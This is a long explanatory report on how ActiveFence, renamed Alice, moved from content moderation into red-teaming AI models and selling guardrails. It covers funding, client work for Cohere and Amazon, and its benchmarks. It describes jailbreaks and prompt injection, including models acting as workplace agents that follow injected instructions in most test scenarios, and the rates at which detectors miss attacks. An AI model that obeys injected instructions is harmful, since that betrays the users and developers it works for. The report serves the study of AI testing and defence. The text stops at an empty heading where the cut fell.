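# ActiveFence's move into generative AI safety: red-teaming and guardrails for model developers

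## How did a content-moderation company come to sell safety services to AI developers?

Alice is an Israeli-American company that tests AI models for weaknesses and sells filters that check their inputs and outputs. It was called ActiveFence until January 2026, and for most of its history it searched the internet for harmful material on behalf of social networks, game companies, marketplaces and other online platforms. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive, founded it in 2018 with Iftach Orr, Alon Porat and Eyal Dykan. It has headquarters in New York and Tel Aviv and about 400 employees, most of them in Israel, according to *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m*, an August 2026 article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

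ActiveFence's older work is in trust and safety, the job of keeping abuse, fraud and illegal content off an online platform. Trust and safety teams deal mostly with user-generated content, the posts, images, videos and messages that users upload. They write the rules, look for violations and decide what to remove. Many also buy threat intelligence, information about abusers and their methods that is often gathered from closed forums.

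A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, on which developers build many applications. Red-teaming means testing a system by imitating the people who would misuse or attack it. For language models, much of this work is writing adversarial prompts, which are inputs meant to make the model produce something it should refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. A simple example is a request for bomb-making instructions in the form of a film scene. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's, such as a line hidden in a web page that an AI assistant reads while doing a task for its user.

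A guardrail is a filter outside the model that checks inputs and outputs against a policy while the system runs. Companies buy guardrails partly because safety training sometimes fails, and partly because a bank or a game studio may want to forbid things that the model's developer allows.

### The business before 2023

ActiveFence drew little public attention until July 2021, when it announced $100 million in funding across two rounds (ActiveFence, 2021). Orbach (2021) reported that the later round raised $80 million and that the company was believed to be worth more than $500 million, a valuation ActiveFence did not confirm. The company had almost 200 employees at the time.

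At that point, ActiveFence mainly sold early warning. It scanned more than three million sources of what it called "malicious chatter" to find where people were planning disinformation campaigns or trading abuse material before any of it reached a large platform. Its customers were the trust and safety teams of social media, streaming, file-sharing, gaming and marketplace companies.

By early 2023 the company was describing its offer in three parts: intelligence research, AI models that detect harmful content, and a moderation platform. The World Economic Forum's *ActiveFence* profile lists the same three. The parts work together when, for example, an analyst finds a new coded phrase in a closed forum, a detection model flags users' posts that contain it, and a moderator reviews those posts in a queue and decides what to do with them. This process works whether or not a human wrote the post,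 which is the main reason the company could later offer much of it to AI developers.

### The turn to generative AI

Accounts differ on when the change began. Globes dates it to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which the company realised that its knowledge of abusers could also protect AI models. According to *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026), Schwartz told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that the generative AI work started in 2022 with the model developer Cohere, before ChatGPT came out.

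ActiveFence's *Why Generative AI Is The Next Frontier in Trust & Safety* (2022) is a blog post dated 21 December 2022, but someone must have revised it after that date. It discusses Google's chatbot Bard and Microsoft's AI version of Bing, which the two companies announced in February 2023. The post is therefore poor evidence of what ActiveFence was thinking in December, including whether it responded quickly to ChatGPT.

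The post is better evidence that the company first saw the problem as content moderation with a new kind of uploader. ActiveFence argued that anyone offering a public AI tool needs a content policy, as a platform does, and that the policy has to cover workarounds, such as the film-scene trick, as well as plain requests. (ActiveFence called such tricks "prompt injections", though most people would now call them jailbreaks.) It also noted that the line between host and user is clear on a social network, whereas a chatbot's user can manipulate the tool itself into producing harmful material, which leaves open who is accountable. Yet the post ended by offering an existing product with nothing made specifically for AI developers, a constantly updated intelligence feed that ActiveFence also used to train its own detection models.

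ActiveFence (2023) announced the first acquisition soon afterwards, on 8 March 2023. It had bought Rewire, a two-year-old London start-up whose founders, Bertie Vidgen and Paul Röttger, had been researchers at Oxford and at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Rewire made models that detect harmful text, including hate speech, insults, violence, sexually explicit language and content about suicide and self-harm. ActiveFence also gained Rewire's method of adversarial data generation. Rewire's staff produced examples that were difficult for a detection model, retrained the model on them, and repeated the process wherever it was still weak. This let them build a classifier from relatively little labelled data.

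That method closely resembles red-teaming, since both involve deliberately searching for inputs that a model handles badly. ActiveFence's announcement of the purchase discusses only the moderation of online platforms. It does not mention generative AI or present the purchase as preparation for the AI business.

Ten weeks later, on 18 May 2023, ActiveFence, which has since renamed itself Alice, published research on how abusers were using generative AI. The same press release (Alice, 2023) listed six services aimed at generative AI companies and larger platforms that wanted to integrate generative AI.

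| Service | What ActiveFence said it does | Closest earlier product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt moderation | Stops prompt injection and jailbreaking | Harmful-content detection, with a new target |
| Output filtering | Detects outputs that break policy, at scale | Harmful-content detection |
| Model safety testing | Keeps AI training data safe | None evident |
| Red-teaming | Finds loopholes in product, policy and enforcement | None evident |
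| Threat landscaping | Reports on dark-web and off-platform threats | Intelligence research |
| Management platform | Handles enforcement from end to end | Moderation platform |

ActiveFence did not say which of the six were new. The right-hand column is an inference from how the company had described itself up to that March, and parts of it could be wrong. Threat landscaping, output filtering and the management platform look like the three older product lines aimed at a new customer. Prompt moderation differs slightly from them. It still filters text, but a jailbreak can be written in polite language, so a model built to detect slurs and threats may miss it.

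Red-teaming and model safety testing have no counterpart in the earlier descriptions. However, "product, policy, and enforcement" is the language of trust and safety teams, and ActiveFence may have probed platforms for loopholes before without advertising it. The name "model safety testing" suggests tests of a finished model, but the one-line description concerns training data, so it is hard to tell from the list what a customer would have received.

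ActiveFence's second acquisition of 2023 was in its older business, content moderation. Alice's *ActiveFence Continues Expansion with Spectrum Labs Acquisition* (2023), dated 7 September, describes the purchase of Spectrum Labs, an American company that moderated text by analysing its context. Spectrum Labs could recognise more than 40 kinds of toxic behaviour across more than 30 languages, according to Intel Capital, one of its investors. ActiveFence also wanted Spectrum's customers, including Riot Games, Grindr and The Meet Group. It planned to build Spectrum's models into ActiveOS, its moderation platform.

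The announcement mentions generative AI once, in a remark by Spectrum's chief executive, Justin Davis, that it was creating new challenges for platforms. The two companies did not disclose the price. According to Grove Ventures' *ActiveFence Acquires Spectrum Labs to Help Fight the Harmful Content Online*, TechCrunch treated the deal as consolidation in a maturing moderation industry that was short of money. That reading fits the facts better than a pivot to AI does, because four months after announcing its AI services, ActiveFence was still spending money on chat moderation for game and dating companies.

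### Layoffs, a new name and a large round

In March 2025 ActiveFence laid off 22 people, 7% of its staff, about half of them in Israel. The company told CTech (*Cyber startup ActiveFence cuts 7% of workforce*) that it was streamlining its operations and was still hiring elsewhere. It did not connect the cuts with AI, and there is no good reason to infer a connection. The figures imply a workforce of roughly 314, hardly more than the "over 300" the company had reported when it bought Rewire two years earlier. CTech, Calcalist's English-language edition, still described ActiveFence as a firm that monitors malicious content online.

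Ten months later, ActiveFence had renamed itself Alice. *Why We Became Alice* (Bar, 2026) gave the company's official reasons on 14 January 2026. Bar wrote that ActiveFence had spent years protecting people from harms that other people created. Now people could also manipulate AI systems into causing harm, and those systems had learned from some of the same malicious content that the company had spent years tracking. Bar argued that a perimeter defence would not stop this risk because it arose inside the product, and that the name ActiveFence suited an earlier internet. In Alice's press release, *The “Secret Sauce” Protecting the Internet is Now Securing AI*, Schwartz made the sales argument more directly: "You cannot secure a model with code alone".

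There was also a commercial reason. Globes reported that AI had become a larger part of the company's operations and that management no longer thought the name described the business. *Alice Rebrands From ActiveFence to Become Core Safety Layer for AI*, published by the investor Grove Ventures, summarises a January interview Schwartz gave to Calcalist and says demand from large platforms such as Amazon and TikTok pushed the company from protecting users into securing models. Schwartz's quoted words are vaguer. He said that large companies had wanted ActiveFence's tools for keeping their own users safe and that the company's income began to move in that direction, but gave no date or amount.

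If Grove reports him accurately, demand came largely from existing customers that were adopting AI themselves. This could still fit the story about Cohere, because a model developer may have been the first client while demand from the older platform customers made it worth reorganising the company around the work. But Grove has owned shares in the company since its first large funding round, and its summary is weaker evidence than figures would be.

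Schwartz also told Calcalist that the company did not need more capital at the time. "We feel we are too big to be acquired today," he said. Grove reports that the company had raised $140 million by then, while CTech reported about $100 million in March 2025. Grove does not explain the difference.

On 25 August 2026 Alice (2026) announced another $140 million in funding, which doubled its total to $280 million. Apax Digital Funds led the round and took a board seat. Samsung and SentinelOne also invested. SentinelOne is a listed cybersecurity company that, as Dina points out, sells to the same buyers as Alice.

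Alice published no valuation, and the reported ones conflict. Schwartz told Bloomberg that the round valued the company at close to $1 billion. Calcalist reported $700 million to $800 million, and Globes, citing unnamed sources, reported $800 million. The gap may come partly from whether the figures include the new investment. A company worth $800 million before a $140 million investment is worth $940 million after it, which is close to Schwartz's figure. This is a guess, because Globes does not specify whether its figure includes the investment. Even the lowest figure is above the roughly $500 million of 2021, but that is not a large rise for five years that included the generative AI boom.

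The company also said it was approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its ongoing subscriptions and other contracts) and that its AI business had grown by more than 500% in two years. SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) attributes both claims to Alice, and no audited accounts are public.

Alice has not disclosed how its revenue divides between platforms and AI customers. The split can't be worked out from the AI business's reported growth of more than 500%, because Alice did not say what the business was growing from. A rise from $2 million to $13 million would fit, and so would a rise from $15 million to $95 million. That growth does mean the AI business is now over six times its earlier size. If Alice was measuring recurring revenue, and the whole company has less than $100 million of it, the AI business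 had less than about $17 million in mid-2024, a year after the six services went on sale, and may have had far less.

Even a published split would depend on how Alice classified its customers. The company names Google both among the AI labs whose models it tests and among the platforms whose users it protects. Amazon and TikTok, which Grove lists as the platforms that led the company into AI, would be just as hard to classify. Alice plans to spend the new money on its AI products, the database of harmful content behind them, and a larger sales organisation for model developers and businesses building with AI.

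## How does its red-teaming of AI models work, and what has it produced?

ActiveFence has described its red-teaming service across brochures, case studies and a job advertisement. These leave out some steps, which can only be inferred from how red-teaming is usually done. There is no single formula, according to *Red teaming for gen AI harms*, a guide from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. People can do the work with or without automated tools, once or repeatedly, and they write different prompts for each model and exercise.

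### The steps of an engagement

An engagement starts with an agreement on what counts as a failure. The company documents this step best in Alice's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026), a case study of its work for Black Forest Labs, which makes the image generator FLUX. (The case study is dated October 2026, but the company published a version under its old name, ActiveFence, so the work is older.) The company and Black Forest Labs agreed on risk thresholds, safety guidelines and content boundaries, and concentrated on child safety, deepfakes and non-consensual intimate images. Without such an agreement the results would mean little, since one image company may allow nudity that another forbids. Customers would normally choose the languages at this stage too, though the company does not describe how.

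Next, analysts write the adversarial prompts. ActiveFence says they follow conversations on the deep and dark web to learn which methods abusers are trying. For Black Forest Labs, specialists in particular harms wrote hundreds of prompts by hand. ActiveFence's *Discover Risks, Deliver Resilience* (2025) describes a more automated process, in which researchers from more than 35 countries write the original material and language models generate variations on it. The variations help a tester see whether a model refuses a request because of its meaning or only because of its wording.

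ActiveFence simulates users who are non-adversarial, semi-adversarial and fully adversarial. Someone who asks a chatbot about self-harm may not be trying to trick it, and testing only jailbreaks would miss a dangerous answer to a sincere question. The tests can also run over several conversational turns and combine text, images, audio and video. ActiveFence's main asset is its knowledge of abusers, and when it advertised for an analyst to write test prompts, it asked for experience with generative AI but did not require a technical background.

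The company says less about how it runs the prompts. For Black Forest Labs, it kept all the images in cloud storage so that analysts could compare rounds of testing. Careful testers usually send each prompt several times, because a model can refuse a request once and comply a minute later. Alice did this in a benchmark it published in 2026, but it has not said whether it does the same in tests for customers.

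Someone then has to label each answer, recording whether it broke the policy, in what way and how badly. ActiveFence promised customers details of why responses were unsafe, so labelling clearly happens, but it did not explain who does it or how often labellers disagree. Many research teams have at least two people label the same sample and measure their agreement, because many answers are borderline.

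The customer's report also contains the prompts, a description of the testing method and a prioritised list of recommendations. ActiveFence offers to retest until the customer has fixed the problems.

Finally, developers can use the labelled answers as training data. ActiveFence's *Ensure Generative AI Safety by Design* advertises labelled datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation, two methods that train a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. One entry might pair a prompt with an unsafe answer and a refusal, and training would then make the refusal more likely. Developers can also use the prompts to evaluate each new version of a model. Standard practice is to keep training and evaluation prompts separate, because a model may learn to refuse the prompts it trained on and still fail on others. ActiveFence's sales material offers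 both kinds of dataset but doesn't explain how the company separates them.

### Cohere

Cohere, which Schwartz has named as ActiveFence's first generative AI client, bought data feeds of annotated risky prompts and used them to train its models to recognise and handle similar requests. It also bought red-teaming of specific features and model releases. ActiveFence describes both services in an undated case study. Late 2023 or 2024 is a reasonable guess, because the company's website was advertising help with the 2024 elections at the time.

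Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, Cohere's head of AI safety, wanted outside expertise for two main reasons. Cohere's models work in many languages, including some that traditional detection systems do not cover, and she was particularly worried about harmful activity in non-Romance languages. She also lacked the time and staff to build specialist knowledge of every kind of abuse, from disinformation to child sexual abuse material. A machine learning team would need years to learn how extremists or child abusers write in a dozen languages, and ActiveFence already employed people with that knowledge.

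Goldfarb-Tarrant said ActiveFence supplied knowledge of harmful content, Cohere supplied knowledge of its models, and the two worked out together what to do. She called ActiveFence one of Cohere's main sources of data for safety evaluation, and she used the red-teaming results to decide what her team should work on next.

She most directly credited ActiveFence with speeding up Cohere's work, saying it had "significantly impacted our iteration speed and confidence in our evaluations and mitigations". Cohere could build its evaluations faster and so release models sooner. She is a customer speaking in ActiveFence's advertisement, but she ran the work and is well placed to know whether it saved her team time.

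The case study is good evidence that a developer found the service useful, but weak evidence of how much harm it prevented. ActiveFence claimed that its findings made Cohere's models less likely to generate harmful content, but it gave no figure, and Goldfarb-Tarrant's quoted remarks contain none either. A before-and-after failure rate on prompts that Cohere had not used in training would have answered much of the question of whether the models became safer.

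### Amazon Nova

Amazon has described ActiveFence's work on Nova, a family of text, image and video models that Amazon launched in December 2024. Because this account comes from the customer, it is better confirmation than a case study on ActiveFence's website. Amazon described ActiveFence as a team of more than 150 specialists who produced over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. It did not say how many prompts were in each category or which Nova models received them.

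Some of the prompts tested whether a model would generate harmful or inappropriate content, such as hate speech, political misinformation and extremism. Others tested how well it resisted attempts to manipulate its behaviour or extract sensitive information. This security testing went beyond ActiveFence's earlier work of looking for harmful content on social networks.

Amazon used other specialists for weapons. Deloitte assessed biological risks, Nemesys Insights assessed radiological and nuclear risks, and a research group at Carnegie Mellon University assessed chemical risks. Deloitte's main test had only 30 questions, compared with ActiveFence's 9,700 prompts, but its experts judged whether each answer was scientifically accurate and how useful it would be to someone planning harm, then probed the worrying answers further. Prompt counts are a poor measure of a test's depth because some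 answers take more expertise to judge. People can often recognise hate speech at a glance, but they need training in biology to tell dangerous instructions from plausible but wrong ones.

Amazon did not report how many of ActiveFence's prompts succeeded or name any fix that resulted from them. It said only that it had revised the models during development in response to feedback from its outside testers collectively. The final models would not show ActiveFence's contribution either, because Amazon's own staff had developed more than 300 attack techniques and were running an automated system that generated new prompts from successful ones.

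### What a test can show

A successful attack proves that a model can fail, but a test that finds no failures proves much less. Suppose ActiveFence had sent a Nova model 485 prompts in one category and the model had handled all of them safely. If the model's true failure rate on such prompts were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^485, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. The tester could then say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 6 in every 1,000 prompts of that kind. A service that received a million of them might still give about 6,000 harmful answers.

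Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the test prompts as a random sample of what users will send. Abusers look for inputs that nobody tested, and they share the ones that work. In its work with Black Forest Labs, ActiveFence reported finding critical risks in every round of testing. That may reflect the testers' skill, and the model was changing between rounds, but it gives no reason to think that another round would have found nothing.

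Failure rates have a different weakness because they depend on the difficulty of the prompts. A team that sends only its best attacks will report a higher failure rate for the same model than a team that sends everything it has written. The rates are most useful when testers run the same prompts against several models, or against one model before and after a change.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examines publicly known exercises and the research literature, and asks whether red-teaming is concrete enough to base regulation on or is "a vague practice better suited to rallying than to rule-making". Amazon's account of ActiveFence's work gives some support to the second view, because a regulator could learn from it that testing took place, and on what scale, but not whether Nova performed well.

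*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) examines whose interests red-teaming protects and who defines problematic behaviour, drawing on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events. In a commercial engagement, the customer has most of the power to decide what counts as a failure. For example, one of Alice's current products looks for cases where a chatbot recommends a competitor's goods or suggests something illegal. The customer considers both to be failures, but only the illegal suggestions matter much to the public.

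The people who write the prompts have received less attention than the models. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) treats red-teaming as labour done by particular people in particular institutions, and calls for more research on it across disciplines. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that the work can damage testers' mental health in ways specific to it. Red-teamers have to play the abuser, thinking up requests and pushing until the model gives a harmful answer, while content moderators mostly review what other people have made. When a developer hires an outside firm such as ActiveFence, the firm's staff take on much of that burden, and the developer may not see it.

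### The company's own benchmarks

ActiveFence has also tested well-known models and publicised the results. It presented its first large attempt, the LLM Safety Review, at a webinar on 23 August 2023, according to Alice's *LLM Safety Review* (2023). It had announced its six services for AI companies three months earlier. Its staff used more than 20,000 prompts to test six language models in seven languages, across four areas: child exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and misinformation.

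Six models, seven languages and four areas make 168 combinations. If the figure of 20,000 counts every prompt sent to every model, each combination received about 120. If all six models received the same 20,000 prompts, each combination received about 700, and the testers had some 120,000 answers to label. ActiveFence doesn't specify which in its descriptions of the Review. It also doesn't name the models or give scores, promising only data on relative strengths and weaknesses, so the descriptions can't be used to judge which developer was doing well in 2023. Developers have since replaced the models of that summer several times, and the Review is now mainly useful as evidence of what ActiveFence wanted to sell.

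ActiveFence called it the "first independent benchmarking report" on the safety of language models. ActiveFence was independent in the sense that it had not built the models, but it had a commercial interest in the results. It was selling safety services to model developers, which gave it a reason to find gaps. At least one developer was a client, so it also had a reason not to embarrass anyone by name. An academic group or a public institute would not have had either incentive to the same degree.

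Some later tests were reported in more detail than others. The advertisement for ActiveFence's *AI Model Safety* mentions seven models and 33 emerging threats but gives no results. In a test on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, ActiveFence simulated a non-expert, an expert and a malicious user. The non-expert got unsafe answers more than 25% of the time, and the other two more than 45%. Those figures count answers that ActiveFence flagged as unsafe, which is a looser standard than the one Deloitte applied for Amazon.

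*ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), the most informative benchmark, came after the name change. It tested eight named models as workplace agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools and company data. Each of the 147 scenarios combined an ordinary task in a field such as finance, law or customer support with an attack, often a prompt injection. Human experts wrote the original attacks. Each model attempted each scenario three times, and a panel of eight AI models scored its security from 0 to 10. A model failed a scenario if any of its three attempts scored below 7.

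In May 2026 the models failed 75% of scenarios on average. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, failed 58%. A model fails a scenario if it fails any of three attempts, so the share of individual attempts that failed could have been anywhere from 25% to 75%. This strict rule makes sense for a company deciding whether to trust an agent with its payroll, since an attacker can usually try more than once.

Alice later tested newer versions of most of the models:

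| Model | Scenarios failed | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54 | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 57% |
| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 88 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93 | 65% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 100 | 70% |

Cohen and Simon Segal also wrote that the best model now failed 17% of scenarios, which contradicts the 24% in their table. The table is probably right, or at least internally consistent, because all seven rates match the failure counts if the second round used 143 scenarios. By either figure, Claude improved a great deal within months. They added that Alice was already helping leading developers close such gaps through training, so the benchmark is also an advertisement. But it names the models and explains the scoring, so outsiders can dispute it in a way they could not dispute the Review's advertised claims.

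Alice published another benchmark, ViSAFE Bench, on 25 November 2026. It tested 14 image generators with 1,510 adversarial prompts and judged half of all the outputs unsafe. Alice warned that a high refusal rate could hide unsafe images. A model can refuse most requests and still produce a very harmful image when it complies.

### From one-off tests to training

Alice now sells most of this work to businesses as part of WonderSuite, a set of products that Johnston (2026) introduced in *Meet WonderSuite* on the day of the name change. One of them, WonderBuild, tests an application before launch. In *WonderBuild*, Alice promises thousands of adversarial tests based on the customer's own policies, with findings ranked by severity and instructions for fixing them. WonderBuild also looks for gaps between those policies and the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model.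 The customer's security and legal teams can use the results to decide whether to launch. Alice offers automated and staff-managed testing, and the findings can feed into WonderFence, its runtime filter.

WonderCheck repeats the tests on live systems, on a schedule or on demand. Even if its owner changes nothing, a chatbot that passed in March may fail in June because a supplier has updated the underlying model. Alice says failures can also come from changes to the application's prompts, shifts in how people use it, and policy adjustments that solve one problem but reopen another. Repeated testing is a sensible response to all of these, but it covers only the attacks that Alice has thought to include.

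Alice Labs, the team behind the workplace benchmark, works with model developers. Alice's *Foundation Models, Fortified for Endurance* offers them training datasets, evaluations and red-teaming, material for training harmful-content detectors, and simulated environments for AI agents. The environments are the newest departure from content moderation. Alice's *Train and Evaluate Safer, More Capable Agents* describes replicas of workplaces, including an online seller's back office and a human resources department, where an agent has to finish its task while resisting prompt injection. Automatic checks and scoring guides turn the agent's performance into a reward, which the developer uses to train it. Because an agent that refused every task would be safe but useless, the environments also score task completion.

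These products could supply the before-and-after measurements that the Cohere and Amazon accounts lack. Alice's *RL environments. Built from real attack patterns* describes a suitable experiment. Alice would train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 86 scenarios and test it on 50 others not used in training. The test would also check whether the model had become worse at its ordinary tasks. Alice announced the design before it had results.

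Alice has since reported a gain on a larger model, NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super. It worked with the Israeli developer AI21 to train the model to resist prompt injection, and reported an improvement of 41 points with no loss of capability. Alice wrote elsewhere that training in its environments had more than doubled Nemotron's resistance. If both statements refer to the same experiment, and the points are percentages of attacks resisted, the model resisted less than 41% of attacks before training and less than 82% after, so more than 18% still worked.

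## How do its guardrails work, and how well do they perform?

### One message, from question to answer

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot behind WonderFence, Alice's guardrail. When a customer types a question, the bank's software sends it to Alice before passing it to the language model. Alice's detectors score the text against the bank's policies; one might check for prompt injection and another for card numbers. Alice returns a verdict, and the bank's software acts on it.

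The most precise public account of the verdicts is *Alice*, a technical guide from LiteLLM, which makes software that passes an application's requests to language models. The guide lists four verdicts. "Allow" sends the message on unchanged. "Block" stops it and returns a notice the bank has written. "Mask" replaces the offending text, such as the card number, and sends on the rest. "Detect" lets the message through but records a warning.

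If the message passes, the model writes an answer, which goes through the same check before the customer sees it. The second check is needed because an innocent question can still lead to a bad answer, such as one recommending a rival bank. Alice logs every decision, and when it detects a problem, LiteLLM also records an identifier that lets the bank's staff find the request later.

If Alice's servers do not respond, LiteLLM blocks the message by default, but the customer can choose to let it through. Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. LiteLLM can cut off such an answer but cannot mask words in it.

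Alice now trains a separate detector for each policy. In *Introducing Guardrails Trained for Your Policies*, Issacharoff (2026) explains that the customer writes a definition and uploads a few labelled examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, and Alice adds examples from its own database of harmful content. According to Alice's *Your policy, enforced properly in 24 hours*, a large language model then labels training examples and records its reasoning, and a much smaller model learns to reproduce the labels without the reasoning. This technique, called distillation, makes the detector fast and cheap to run. The small model can also learn the large one's mistakes, so it helps that customers can check Alice's understanding of their policy before training starts.

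The software converts disguised spellings to a standard form before scoring the text. Alice retrains the detector on errors it finds in live traffic and red-teaming, and says it releases a new version only if that version fixes the errors without breaking anything that worked.

### Why not train the model instead?

Safety training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while a guardrail leaves them unchanged. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for adding a guardrail because weights are expensive to update and because safety training alone leaves no second defence against an attacker who gets past it. Many companies also rent their model from a developer and have little control over its training.

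Ming and colleagues describe a guardrail sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor. It adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. This makes Alice's promise of 24-hour updates plausible, although Alice has not published comparable measurements.

Training a model to refuse attacks still matters because a filter will miss some of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails to refuse 10% of attacks and its filter misses 15%. If the two failed independently, only 1.5% of attacks would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, since attacks that the filter misses may also be harder for the model to recognize.

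### From prompt moderation to WonderFence

ActiveFence began offering prompt moderation and output filtering, the two halves of a guardrail, in May 2023. By 2025 it was selling them together as Real-Time Guardrails. The product's AWS Marketplace listing, *Real-Time Guardrails*, advertises customisable policies and tools for monitoring an application. The product became WonderFence, part of the WonderSuite range that Alice introduced in January 2026.

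Alice has edited its 2025 posts to use the new names, so it is hard to tell how much changed apart from the name. The clearest addition is the policy-specific training that Issacharoff announced in May 2026. Customers can also block keywords, apply a policy to prompts, answers or both, and set different policies for different AI agents. A detect-only mode flags messages for staff without interrupting users, so a company can try out a policy before enforcing it.

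Alice's *WonderFence* product page lists text, images, audio and video, and more than 20 languages, but Alice's account of the Databricks integrations mentions protection in more than 117 languages. Alice does not explain the difference or publish accuracy figures for most of the languages.

The company advertises a response time under 100 milliseconds. Its best evidence is a test in *Every Millisecond Counts* (Berger and Knaany, 2025), which sent about 30,000 prompts to the live service with ten detectors running. The average response time was 69 milliseconds, within the advertised limit, but a tenth of requests took more than 101 milliseconds and a twentieth took more than 119.

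Alice's other pages give inconsistent limits for the delay. *Know how often your AI refuses a legitimate request* gives 120 milliseconds as the limit for 95% of requests in one place and for 99% in another. In its *AI Security Reference*, Alice promises only a delay of under 150 milliseconds. Few people chatting with a bank would notice any of these delays, even twice per exchange. Berger and Knaany gave no times for images, audio or video, which usually take longer to process.

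In July 2025, *Building Safer AI Agents on Databricks with Alice WonderFence* (Knaany and Berger, 2025) announced that developers could add the WonderFence guardrail to agents built with the Mosaic AI Agent Framework from Databricks, a large data and AI software company. Developers had to add it to each agent's code. In June 2026, Databricks connected WonderFence to Unity Gateway, a central checkpoint for a company's AI traffic. An administrator can now attach one policy there that applies to every agent's requests, answers and use of tools.

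Databricks has confirmed the newer integration. *Building an open ecosystem for AI governance with Unity Gateway* (Nasi, Albano and Kathapurkar, 2026) lists Alice among ten security and monitoring partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It describes what each product does but does not compare the products or give the number of customers using Alice's.

### The 2025 AI Security Benchmark

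ActiveFence's main published evidence of accuracy is an August 2025 benchmark that compared six prompt-injection detectors and ranked ActiveFence's first. Four measures matter most here. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags.

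Johnston (2025), in *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary*, gives these results:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ActiveFence | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.857 | 5.4% |
| ProtectAI | 0.580 | 0.723 | 0.643 | 27.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 0.793 | 0.511 | 0.621 | 7.0% |
| Bedrock (Amazon) | 0.712 | 0.463 | 0.561 | 9.8% |
| Deepset | 0.395 | 0.955 | 0.558 | 77.0% |
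| Azure (Microsoft) | 0.838 | 0.273 | 0.412 | 2.8% |

Deepset caught more attacks than ActiveFence but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless prompts. Azure had about half ActiveFence's false-positive rate but missed most attacks. Alice's *AI Security Reference* tells buyers that the guardrails built into AI platforms have "high false positive rates", which doesn't fit Azure's result in the company's own test.

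The test used more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages. The harmless prompts included ordinary questions and questions with alarming words, such as a student asking how a cyberattack works. The attacks included attempts to produce hate speech or misinformation and attempts to override instructions. Johnston does not give the share of harmless prompts, but it can be calculated from the scores. ActiveFence's precision means 11 false alarms for every 89 attacks caught. Its recall implies about 108 attacks for those 89 catches, and its false-positive rate implies about 204 harmless prompts for those 11 false alarms. About 65% of the prompts were therefore harmless, and the other five rows give almost the same figure.

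Johnston reports that ActiveFence scored highest in all 13 languages but prints F1 scores for only three:

| Language | ActiveFence | Deepset | ProtectAI | Meta | Bedrock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 0.790 | 0.713 | 0.618 | 0.403 | 0.382 |
| Dutch | 0.781 | 0.712 | 0.367 | 0.307 | 0.229 |
| Chinese | 0.780 | 0.704 | 0.468 | 0.568 | 0.011 |

ActiveFence's lead over Deepset is much smaller here than in the overall results, and its scores are lower than its overall 0.857, so it presumably did better in some other languages, perhaps English.

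The summary does not say who wrote the prompts or where they came from, beyond naming two public classifications of attacks, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS. Alice offers the full report as a download, but neither the download page nor the summary links to the prompts, so an outsider can't rerun the test using those pages alone. The source of the prompts matters because ActiveFence trains its detectors on its own collection of attacks. If the test prompts came from the same collection, its detector would have had an advantage over the other five even if no prompt appeared in both training and testing.

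### Why a good score can still mean many false alarms

Even an accurate benchmark score can mislead a buyer, because attacks are usually much rarer in real traffic than in a test. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Test | Live service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacks among them | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attacks caught | 85 | 850 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 15 | 16,650 |
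| Precision | 85% | about 5% |
| Recall | 85% | 85% |

In the test, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.85. In both columns, the filter catches 85% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 60. The live service gets so many harmless prompts that about 19 of every 20 alarms are false. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A bank that blocked every flagged message would turn away fewer than 2% of its legitimate messages, which it might tolerate. But if its staff had to review every alarm, they would spend nearly all of their review time on harmless messages.

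ActiveFence's published rates give a lower precision. If 1,000 of a million prompts were attacks, its detector would catch 826 and wrongly flag about 54,000, so only 1.5% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. Precision is probably higher in practice, because the benchmark deliberately included harmless prompts that look dangerous, and ordinary customers send fewer of those. The five competitors would have even lower precision by the same calculation, so ActiveFence's ranking would not change.

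A company can adjust a filter to raise fewer false alarms, but the filter then catches fewer attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) reports this trade-off for PromptGuard, an earlier Meta detector. At its standard setting, PromptGuard caught 23% of prompt injections and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. At a setting that lowered false alarms to 1%, it caught 13% of injections.

### What independent studies found

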